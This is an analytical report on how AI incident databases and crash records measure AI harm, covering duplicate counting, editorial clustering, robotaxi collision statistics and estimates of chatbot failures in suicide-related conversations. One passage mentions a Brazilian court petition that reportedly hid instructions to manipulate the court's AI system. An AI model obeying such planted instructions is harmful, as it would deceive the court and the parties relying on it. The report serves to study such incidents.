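The AIID depends on people who send in articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Because so few people supply most of the material, the count can change when a handful of them have more or less time.

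Editors then decide what counts as one incident. The AIID's definition covers an "alleged harm or near harm event", so the allegation doesn't need proof, and most titles contain a word such as "reportedly" or "purportedly". Editors sometimes group related events. One entry covers Waymo robotaxis that reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, while two delivery robots that hit Chicago bus shelters two days apart have separate entries. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how journalists and editors divide up events.

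The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to select cases. A news-intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. AIM listed about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 and 19,051 two months later, a gain of roughly 23 a day. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added fewer than two a day between May and July.

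The difference also appears when researchers look for one kind of harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (another public collection) and 47 from the AIID. They had removed duplicates, so a case that appeared in several collections may be counted under only one. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that each collection's total depends heavily on how its makers gather news reports and group them into incidents.

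AIM's automated method can count the same event more than once. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles published further apart as separate events. A death, the resulting lawsuit and the settlement could become three entries. Duplicates also occur within a single day. On 12 September 2026, AIM logged one hazard for AI executives calling for slower development and another for Anthropic and OpenAI committing to it.

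Some entries describe a trend instead of an event. OECD's *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023) records a report by the identity-verification company Onfido that deepfake fraud had increased 31-fold. OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) combines $893 million of losses in the United States, £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain and gambling fraud in Africa. Mengesha and colleagues call such entries composite narratives, and each adds one to the total, the same as an entry for a single scam.

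The software can also apply the definitions loosely. In November 2026, scammers in Kastoria, Greece, used an AI-generated voice to imitate an elderly couple's daughter, but her mother recognized the fraud. According to the OECD entry, the couple lost nothing, but the attempt counts as an incident partly because attempted harm qualifies. AIM's definition requires actual harm, although the couple's distress might meet it. Another entry classifies a Microsoft outage as an AI incident, even though it notes that the company denied AI had caused it.

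Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect of these problems by searching both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Among American cases in AIM, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries grew almost tenfold while distinct cases tripled, but three cases are too few to establish a trend.

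Matching entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose from two to 12. Both earlier entries concerned individual suicides. The later ones were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composites that each combined multiple cases. Two of the composites covered so many people that the estimated number of harmful events in the 12 entries ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000. Human editors had prevented most duplication, but an entry could still represent one person or many thousands.

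Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much AI harm goes unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is fair for the amount of harm in a given year, but it doesn't make the trend reliable. Heavily covered stories generate more duplicates, so growth in coverage can look like growth in harm.

### A cluster from Kosovo

The AIID's batch for May to July 2026 shows how much an editor's choices can affect the count. Of its 148 new entries, 88 have incident dates before May, 56 fall within the three months and four have no date, so the batch is a poor guide to what happened that quarter.

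Fifteen of them concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election prompted a closer look at local coverage, then a search for earlier cases that the foreign press had ignored. Six of the 15 date from August to December 2025. They include fake airport videos of voters arriving from abroad, some to support the prime minister and others to oppose him.

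Kosovo has fewer than two million people. If searches everywhere found as many cases per person, the AIID would gain tens of thousands of entries. This estimate is rough, because Kosovo had an unusual number of elections and Atherton searched there after something had already turned up. But it suggests that much published evidence is missing from the database.

Atherton warns that such concentrations "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred" in a country, at a company or during the quarter. The same batch also contains clusters of robotaxi incidents and older chatbot cases. The warning applies to the batch's total as well. The previous batch had 109 entries. The new one has 39 more, and the Kosovo cases account for 15 of them. That comparison is uneven, because Atherton had also been searching Balkan news for the previous batch.

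Late entries also change the record of earlier years. The batch includes 41 incidents from 2025 and four from 2024. Adding these to the AI Index's totals of 362 and 233 would raise the growth from 2024 to 2025 from 55% to 70%. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page tells users not to treat the collection as "a static data product".

That page defines "reporting lag" as the time between an incident and the publication of its first report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average lag of 170 days for self-driving vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. These figures are only loosely comparable, because a few very late reports can greatly raise an average but barely change a median. Deepfakes are also public from the moment someone posts them, while a minor crash may become public only through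 a later investigation.

Neither figure includes the wait between an article's publication and its entry in the database. If local media covered a Kosovo deepfake the day after it appeared in August 2025, the reporting lag would be one day, but the AIID did not list the case until at least eight months later. Cases involving prominent kinds of harm can wait as long. The July 2025 suicide of a Montreal web developer, which allegedly followed conversations with ChatGPT, entered the database in the same batch. A recent quarter may therefore show few incidents only because the editors have not yet processed its cases.

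### Two databases that read the same news

The AI Index reports that incident counts in the AIID and AIM have both risen sharply. If the two databases were independent, this would be good evidence that harm is increasing, as when a hospital's incident reports and a review of its patients' records both show more harm. But Mengesha and colleagues think the databases probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, mainly news articles. If harm stayed level while newspapers covered twice as much of it, both counts could double.

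The agreement between AIM and the AIID rules out some explanations. An AIID editor's decision to search Kosovo's local news can't explain the rise in AIM, and the OECD's changes to its software can't explain the rise in the AIID. The rise in both suggests that the press is publishing more about AI harms, but it doesn't show whether more harms are occurring.

Other well-known figures add even less evidence because they all draw on the AIID. The AI Index takes its annual totals from the AIID, and Our World in Data takes them from the AI Index. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports, and its website acknowledges that voluntary submission introduces some sampling bias. A rising line on all three sites therefore doesn't mean that three organisations have independently confirmed the trend.

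### Attention and familiarity

Public attention can make a case more likely to pass almost every filter. A family that has read about chatbot deaths is more likely to look at a relative's messages. Lawyers know that such cases exist, reporters look for more of them, and readers send the articles to the AIID. Attention can increase counts most for harms that databases usually miss. In the invented example, doubling both the share of benefit errors that pass attribution and the share that pass disclosure would quadruple their count, while the count of chatbot deaths would less than triple even if every case passed every filter.

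AIID Incidents 1487 to 1491 concern people who allegedly used ChatGPT around violent attacks in Florida, Finland, Israel and Maine. The events took place between February 2025 and April 2026, but editors appear to have gathered them together, since the entries are numbered consecutively. A chart of entries by the date they were added would show a sudden cluster of violence, even though the events were spread over 14 months.

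Attention can also cause false positives. People who expect deepfakes may label an ordinary edited video as AI-generated, and the AIID's use of "purportedly" does not settle whether AI was used. The six filters do not account for these errors because they describe only how real cases get lost.

As a type of incident becomes familiar, new cases are less likely to enter a database. The first lawyer to cite invented cases from a chatbot made international news, but the hundredth may get a paragraph in a local paper or no coverage. Mengesha and colleagues associate novelty, among other features, with a high chance of inclusion. They also argue that individual incident reports can no longer measure a harm once it is common enough to show up in population surveys, as non-consensual sexual deepfakes are. The number of reported incidents could then level off or fall while the harm continued to spread.

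Newer incidents in the AIID may be receiving less coverage. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, an average of 4.9 each. By October 2025, Abraham and colleagues counted about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Even if every additional report concerned a new incident, the new incidents averaged about 2.3 reports each. Journalists may have lost interest in familiar failures, AIID editors may have been finding more obscure cases, or later coverage of the newer incidents may not have arrived yet. McGregor (2020) noted in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational, so a falling average could also mean that the new cases are milder.

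### How a blog post became a "study"

On 2 February 2026 the AIID published a blog post about its latest 108 entries. In the first section, headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", Atherton described scams in which a faked politician or celebrity endorses an investment, and called them the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch. The post listed examples but did not count the scams or compare them with an earlier period.

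Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) followed on 9 February and attributed the finding to "a study by the AI Incident Database". It added an estimate that British consumers had lost £9.4 billion to fraud in nine months, a figure that does not appear in Atherton's post.

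Deepfakes may well have become a standard tool of fraud, but AIID data could not have shown this. The database leaves out frauds committed without AI, so it cannot be used to work out what share of all frauds involve deepfakes. Scams and impersonation made up about a fifth of the entries in each of the next two batches, but that share depends on what other AI incidents journalists and editors found.

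Abraham and colleagues, who include Sean McGregor of the organisation behind the AIID, think the episode shows that the public wants statements about AI risk and that those who make them have a responsibility to get them right. Atherton's next post said that the prominence of deepfake scams reflected what the press reported and what the AIID took in. The August post added the explicit warning about frequency. Journalists looking for a trend had inferred one from a list of cases, and more careful wording in February might have prevented some of the confusion.

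### What the databases do well

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm exists, even if the database is incomplete. For example, the AIID lists a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden instructions intended to manipulate the court's AI system. The entry doesn't show how many petitions contain such instructions, but courts that use similar software now have a reason to check for them.

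The databases also preserve accounts of how harm happens. The February post is strongest where it describes the steps of an investment scam. Fraudsters fake an endorsement by a familiar person, spread it through social media advertising and adjust it according to what attracts clicks. They then lead victims through a series of pages or messages that ends in a money transfer. In cases from the Balkans, scammers choose doctors and presenters whom local people trust. Banks, advertising platforms and police can use this information to decide where to intervene, even if they don't know how many people the scam has reached.

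McGregor's original design collected several reports of each incident partly because people often disagree about what happened. A company's statement, a victim's account and a court filing can identify different causes, and a count alone would omit these differences. Sometimes a single incident is enough to prompt action. In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi reportedly drove into a fire scene obscured by smoke, and a recall followed to improve the detection of heavy smoke.

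## Self-driving cars: news reports compared with mandatory crash records

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report each collision within ten days, however slight the damage, and to report its self-driving mileage every year. These records are similar to a hospital record review because they include crashes whether or not journalists cover them. Abraham and colleagues used them to test how well the AI Incident Database (AIID) tracks events on the road.

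### News incidents against California collisions

The study drew on 75 self-driving incidents and their 565 reports from the AIID, dated July 2014 to February 2025. For each month from 2019 onward, Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID incidents with the collisions that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

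The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123. Because news might arrive late, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was only 0.199, at a two-month shift, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "no evidenced occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". They did this once with the AIID counts and once with the DMV counts, and the two sortings agreed in 15.3% of months. Luck alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* is the improvement over luck as a share of the largest improvement possible:

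**kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 0.062 is barely better than chance. However, the sortings could not match in 46 of the months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, which put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, and California's records never produced that phase because they had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the sortings agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That agreement is still weak, but stronger than the kappa implies.

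A search for abrupt shifts found three in the AIID series and five in the DMV series, but only two coincided. The DMV's shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 did not appear in the AIID. Abraham and colleagues think these probably reflect pandemic-era changes in testing and the suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. But Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023, two months after the last of these shifts, so the timing matches only loosely.

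### What the weak correlation shows

The two series cover different sets of crashes, so they would not match even if news coverage were perfect. The AIID set includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas whose human drivers were supposed to be supervising. Abraham and colleagues removed the Tesla crashes only in a later part of the study.

Small counts also lower the correlation. Suppose California averages nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the news covers a random 7% of them. That would produce about 0.6 incidents a month and leave just over half of all months empty, much like the AIID. Even with this constant capture probability, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would largely determine whether a month had zero, one or two incidents. The observed correlation of 0.123 is lower than that even at the top of its margin of error,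 which runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.33. The mismatch in populations could account for the difference.

The number of months is also in doubt. Abraham and colleagues date the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they give its length as 85. Their percentages fit only 85 months. For example, 13 of 85 is 15.3%, and no whole number of months out of 74 gives that figure. Eleven extra months barely change the margin of error, but they would matter more if one series had no data for them and the analysis counted them as months with no incidents.

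The study is good evidence that the AIID's monthly count is a poor guide to how many collisions California had that month. It is much weaker evidence about yearly trends, which are less affected by chance, or about serious crashes, since California's records include many collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. A fairer test would compare yearly counts of the AIID's California robotaxi incidents with yearly counts of California collisions that injured someone.

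### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues also divided the AIID incidents by the miles that companies reported to California from December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was nearly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the true rate had stayed level, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The data are compatible with a falling rate, a flat one or a slight rise. The researchers concluded that growing deployment, not growing risk, explains the number of incidents, which may well be true, but this test doesn't establish it.

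The monthly rates are very noisy. Companies reported 23.4 million miles over the period, or about half a million a month. One extra incident in an average month therefore raises that month's rate by two per million miles, nearly double the four-year fall.

The mileage data also cover only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere, and they seem to be incomplete. They peak at 1.05 million miles a month, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) lists 18.5 million driverless miles for Waymo alone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, an average of 1.5 million a month. The most likely reason is that the state's mileage reports cover testing and leave out commercial rides. If so, most of the missing miles would fall near the end of the period, and including them would make the rate fall faster.

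Abraham and colleagues think that people who know the industry can learn more from the AIID than these statistics show. They read the entries and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022, and Cruise's exit after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. But they already knew this history, so it was not a blind test. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, which would leave mileage as the main cause of any rise in incidents. That assumption is reasonable for a mature product, but it rules out in advance any growth in harm per mile.

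### The federal reporting order

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports nationwide since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

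Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company's duty to report starts when it has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a customer, a lawsuit or the media. A robotaxi's sensors will normally alert its operator to a crash. But a company that sells cars with driver assistance may learn of one only from the news, so press coverage can raise even the number of mandatory reports.

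Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The threat of fines makes reporting more complete but does not guarantee that companies report everything. Cruise had to sign a consent order with NHTSA in 2024 after failing to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian.

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. It gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, replacing a one-day deadline, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Four other changes lower the number of reports or crashes on file even if the cars drive exactly as before:

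| Earlier rule | Rule since June 2025 | Effect with no change in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Report any property damage in a self-driving crash | Report damage likely to exceed $1,000, and smaller damage only in certain cases, such as a crash with no other vehicle | Fewer crashes |
| A towed vehicle makes any covered crash reportable | A towed vehicle counts only if a self-driving vehicle was involved | Fewer driver-assistance crashes |
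| Every company responsible for the vehicle reports the crash | One report is enough unless another company has different information | Fewer reports, same crashes |
| Companies file monthly even with no crashes | Companies with no crashes file nothing | Fewer filings, same crashes |

The crash categories have also changed. NHTSA says companies had sometimes labelled driver-assistance systems as self-driving, and vice versa. Its charts now sort crashes by the system that was engaged, whereas they previously used a field recording whether the vehicle had a self-driving system at all. Correcting a label or changing the sorting method can move crashes from one line on a chart to another.

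### One set of crashes, four totals

Teoh and colleagues, who work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Depending on what one counts, the same driving produces very different totals:

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the system driving and a usable description | 736 |
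| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |

Switching from the third definition to the fourth would cut the count by 78%. The 2025 amendment moved in that direction, but probably not as far. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that robotaxis carry expensive sensors that a light bump can break, so many trivial crashes will still cause more than $1,000 in damage.

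Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mph. If all of those cause under $1,000 of damage and no longer have to be reported, a fleet with 1,000 reportable crashes a year would then have 590. Its crashes could increase by 69% before the count returned to 1,000, and someone unaware of the rule change would think the number of crashes had stayed the same.

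Even so, the federal count has climbed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, identified 828 eligible incidents in 2021–2024 and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, a fourfold rise from about 20 a month to 81. Waymo's driverless mileage grew about tenfold, from an average of 1.2 million miles a month through the end of 2024 to about 12 million a month over the next year and a half. Growth in driving was therefore large enough to explain the extra crashes. The comparison doesn't show that driving became safer, because Jang's figures cover every company and include test drives with a human on board, and the damage threshold changed partway through.

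Company practice can also affect how serious the crashes look. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Self-driving cars are usually the ones hit, often while standing still, so damage alone should not produce this pattern. Fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. A company that changed this policy would change its number of tow-away crashes even if its cars drove exactly as before.

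The federal files give a rough upper limit on the share of incidents the AIID captures. If all 75 of its incidents had happened in the United States between July 2021 and December 2024, they would equal less than 8% of the 977 in the federal files and almost half of the 159 that a person might have reported to police. The real shares must be lower, because the 75 span more than ten years and include Teslas.

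### A rising count with a known cause

Companies do not have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does so in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues' figures for its driverless cars show how the identity works when two of its three factors are known:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person might have reported to police | 16 | 47 | 2.9 |
| Driverless miles (millions) | 9.1 | 40.0 | 4.4 |
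| Crashes per million miles | 1.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |

The reviewers applied the same standard to both years, and companies had a similar duty to report, so the chance that a crash was recorded should have changed little. Crashes nearly tripled because Waymo drove more than four times as far. It is less certain that each mile became safer, because with so few crashes, the rate per mile in the later year could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2 times the earlier rate. The mix of cities also changed, as Waymo expanded in Los Angeles and started in Austin.

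### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, covered 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places at the same times of the week:

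| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

Matching the time and place matters because Waymo does more of its driving late at night and in dense areas than most people do. Human drivers at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that Waymo had 359 fewer crashes with injuries than those drivers would have had, with 53% of the avoided crashes falling between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

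Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. Outsiders can check the crashes in the federal files, but not the mileage. Teoh and colleagues, who have no Waymo co-authors but use the same mileage data, found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their study covers an earlier 50 million miles and is still a preprint. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Waymo had only two such crashes in Austin, too few to judge.

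### Unreported human crashes

Crash records for human drivers are also incomplete. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the capture probability is about 68%. A robotaxi company has to report every injury it learns of, so comparing its reports directly with police records would make human drivers look safer than they are.

On its public safety page, Waymo deals with this by raising the human figure. In 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the adjusted human figure of 3.77. Multiplying 3.77 by 0.68 removes the adjustment, which lowers the human figure to about 2.6 and the reduction to 74%. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the adjustment for human under-reporting, although its size does. The unadjusted advantage would disappear only if Waymo were leaving out about three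 quarters of its own injury crashes.

The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ in the cities where it operates. Waymo makes no adjustment for serious-injury crashes. It also makes none for crashes with airbag deployments, because nobody has estimated how many of those go unreported. If people fail to report some of the crashes in these two groups, the published reductions are too small. Minor crashes are much harder to compare. Waymo's page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would mean multiplying the human count by 2.5 or by 3.3.

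Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach. They left the human figures unchanged and removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on a label, and all three discussed the crashes where that didn't happen. The labels depend on judgment, but they fit other evidence, since police were involved in 16% of the crashes labelled not reportable, 42% of those labelled "maybe" and 68% of those labelled reportable. Jang had a language model apply a similar test, and it labelled 27% of crashes reportable or "maybe", close to the 22% that Teoh and colleagues found.

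Both tests rely on crash descriptions written by the companies, and these descriptions can omit details. Jang found that the model had labelled 7.5% of injury crashes not reportable because the description never mentioned the injury. Such errors make robotaxis look safer, but they would have to be extremely common to reverse the result. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Waymo's rate would equal the human one only if 139 of those rejections were wrong.

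Empty cars are a more serious problem for the injury figures. The robotaxi was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes, so fewer people could be hurt. Among the more severe crashes that Jang studied, 28% of those involving an empty robotaxi injured someone, compared with 44% for occupied robotaxis and 66% for human drivers. Jang calculates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and humans. So part of the reduction in injuries per mile comes from carrying fewer people, not from better driving. The reduction is still real for everyone else on the road, although Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could cancel it out if they add enough traffic.

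## Estimates that divide AI harm by AI use

Robotaxis have a natural unit of exposure, the mile, but most other AI systems have no equivalent. It is often unclear whether to count users, conversations, money spent or attempts at fraud, and few companies have to publish any of these. Researchers have therefore estimated AI use from web traffic, company announcements and the popularity of software. Most of the resulting calculations suggest that harm per use is falling while use grows, but they depend heavily on which measure of use the researchers chose.

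### A question precise enough to count

"Are chatbots causing more self-harm?" could be a question about users, conversations, injuries or deaths. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start by defining who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. In their chatbot study, for example, they ask in how many conversations per calendar year a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and got an inadequate response.

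They then estimate harm and exposure in two consecutive periods. The best source is a direct count, such as the crash reports that robotaxi companies must file. Without one, they combine partial sources, and if those are too weak, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the experts disagree or the range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. They use incident databases to set a minimum for harm.

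The last step classifies the harm by the direction of two trends:

| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of the trends, so a "receding" harm may still injure far more people than an "escalating" one.

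### Conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For their estimate of exposure to chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to everyone in the United States who uses any chatbot, which they estimated at about 34 million people a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They calculated those numbers from ChatGPT's worldwide users, the American share of them (18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

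To estimate harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share of inadequate responses in OpenAI's tests. They assumed this share was 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5's release in August, and 8% after an October update. The table splits 2025 at those dates, assuming that the number of users grew evenly through the year, so its figures for parts of the year are rough.

| Period | Conversations | Assumed share inadequate | Inadequate responses |
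|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |

Inadequate responses rose about 1.7 times, to 4 million, but their share of all conversations fell to about 33%, so the harm is "mitigating".

On these assumptions, inadequate responses climbed to roughly 600,000 a month by July 2025, then fell by more than three quarters to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. The yearly totals don't show this drop, so someone who saw only those totals would think total harm was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses reversals within a period.

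If the rate stayed at 8%, the total number of inadequate responses would probably be well below 2025's in 2026. To produce 4 million of them, Americans would need to have about 50 million such conversations in a year, four times as many as in 2025. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million for February.

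### How sure the classification is

Mengesha and colleagues assign 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating", in which both use and harm per use rise. They get these weights by drawing many random values for each estimate, classifying every draw and counting the results. They set the spread so that 95% of the values fall within a factor of two of each harm estimate and a factor of 1.5 of each exposure estimate.

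The method adjusts the weights to make them more cautious, so they are not ordinary probabilities. A direct calculation from the same inputs gives about an 82% chance that harm per use fell, a 14% chance that it rose and a 4% chance that it changed by less than about 5%. The method then limits the total weight on the four categories to the difference between the first two figures, 68%, and calls the rest unclassifiable. The 31.6% unclassifiable share therefore mostly reflects disagreement among the draws about whether harm per use rose or fell, with a small part reflecting the chance of a flat trend.

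The random draws also treat harm and exposure as separate estimates, but here the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by an assumed failure rate. The fall in harm per use therefore comes entirely from the failure rates that Mengesha and colleagues used. If the 0.15% is too high or too low by the same proportion in both years, the two totals change but the shares of 60% and 33% do not. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's test results.

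### What the failure rates measure

OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the warning for a different set of tests. In these tests, the August model gave unsafe responses in 13% of cases involving an intent to self-harm and 20% of cases involving instructions for self-harm. The October model did so in 7% and 11%, respectively.

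The estimate of 2.4 million inadequate responses in 2024 is therefore probably much too high. If chatbots failed in 6% of ordinary conversations about suicide instead of 60%, the number would be 240,000. The trend could still be right if failures in ordinary conversations fell by the same proportion as failures in the tests. There is some evidence that they did. OpenAI estimates that inadequate responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in actual use after the October update and other new safeguards, which is close to the assumed 60% drop (from 20% to 8%).

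The assumed drop from 60% to 20% in August has much weaker support. Clinicians who compared 630 responses to difficult conversations found that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the older model on which the 60% figure is based. Reducing 60% by 52% would leave about 29%, not 8%. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which GPT-5 gave more harmful responses than GPT-4o. The group blamed a design change from refusing dangerous requests to answering them in a supposedly safe way.

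Suppose the August release brought no improvement and the October update cut failures to 29%. There would then be about 6 million inadequate responses in 2025, or half of all the conversations. Harm per use would still have fallen, but only from 60% to about 50%. With the same margins of error, more than 70% of the weight would move to "unclassifiable".

The estimate also extends OpenAI's results to its competitors. An update to ChatGPT does not improve Google's Gemini or Character.AI, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years. If every other company's chatbot had stayed at 60%, inadequate responses in 2025 would have reached about 5.3 million, or 44% of conversations. This matters especially for companion apps, where users talk to invented characters. These apps have fewer users than ChatGPT, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree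 with the user. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involve teenagers, and suggest estimating that group separately.

OpenAI counts inadequate responses rather than injuries. It includes any response that does not fully meet its standards, which can mean one that shows sympathy but fails to suggest professional help. Clinicians judging the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether they were acceptable. Most people who receive an inadequate response will not hurt themselves because of it, and some who receive good responses may still hurt themselves. The deaths at issue in lawsuits often followed thousands of messages, and earlier models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. Counting every conversation equally therefore gives little weight to the few long ones that may account for most of the harm.

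Test scores for responses also leave out other safeguards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report of one such failure. No response score would reveal it, because a chatbot can answer a teenager well even when the system meant to warn the family does nothing.

### Deepfakes, search interest and popular software

Nobody publishes even a partial count of deepfake use. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents, dated March 2017 to September 2025, from the AI Incident Database (AIID). They estimated exposure from the popularity of eight free deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can mark projects they like with a star. They counted the stars and halved each one's weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

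They also tried to adjust for public attention, measured by worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". Their model predicts each month's incidents from the stars, the searches and a smooth curve over time. They then looked for lasting jumps in the gap between the actual and predicted numbers of incidents.

The largest lasting jump came in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. Over the remaining 43 months, the gap averaged above its long-run level. Abraham and colleagues link the change to the release of better face-swapping tools and call it irreversible, because nobody can recall a free program that thousands of people have already copied. They contrast this with self-driving cars, where a few identifiable companies can stop their fleets after a serious crash.

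The date of the main jump is uncertain. The main analysis, which halved the weight of stars every 24 months, put it in March 2022. A repeat test with the same stated settings put it in September 2021, and halving the weight every six or 12 months moved it to February 2022. The months before the jump also contain very little information, with an average of 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month. The published formula uses the logarithm of each month's count, which is undefined for a month with no incidents, so the size of the jump depends partly on the number used in place of zero.

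Dividing the same data into shorter periods undermines the word "irreversible". Estimated risk was high from January 2023 to January 2025, then fell back almost to the long-run average. Yet the final eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. Incidents had roughly doubled, but the star count used to measure available tools had grown too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous relative to their use or the star count had just grown faster than the incidents.

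The jump in level after 2022 is what remains after the model's smooth curve has accounted for much of the growth over time, so it is not a rate of harm per deepfake. GitHub stars are also a weak measure of use. They reflect programmers' interest, while a scammer may use a commercial voice-cloning service that has no stars.

#### Does search interest measure attention or harm?

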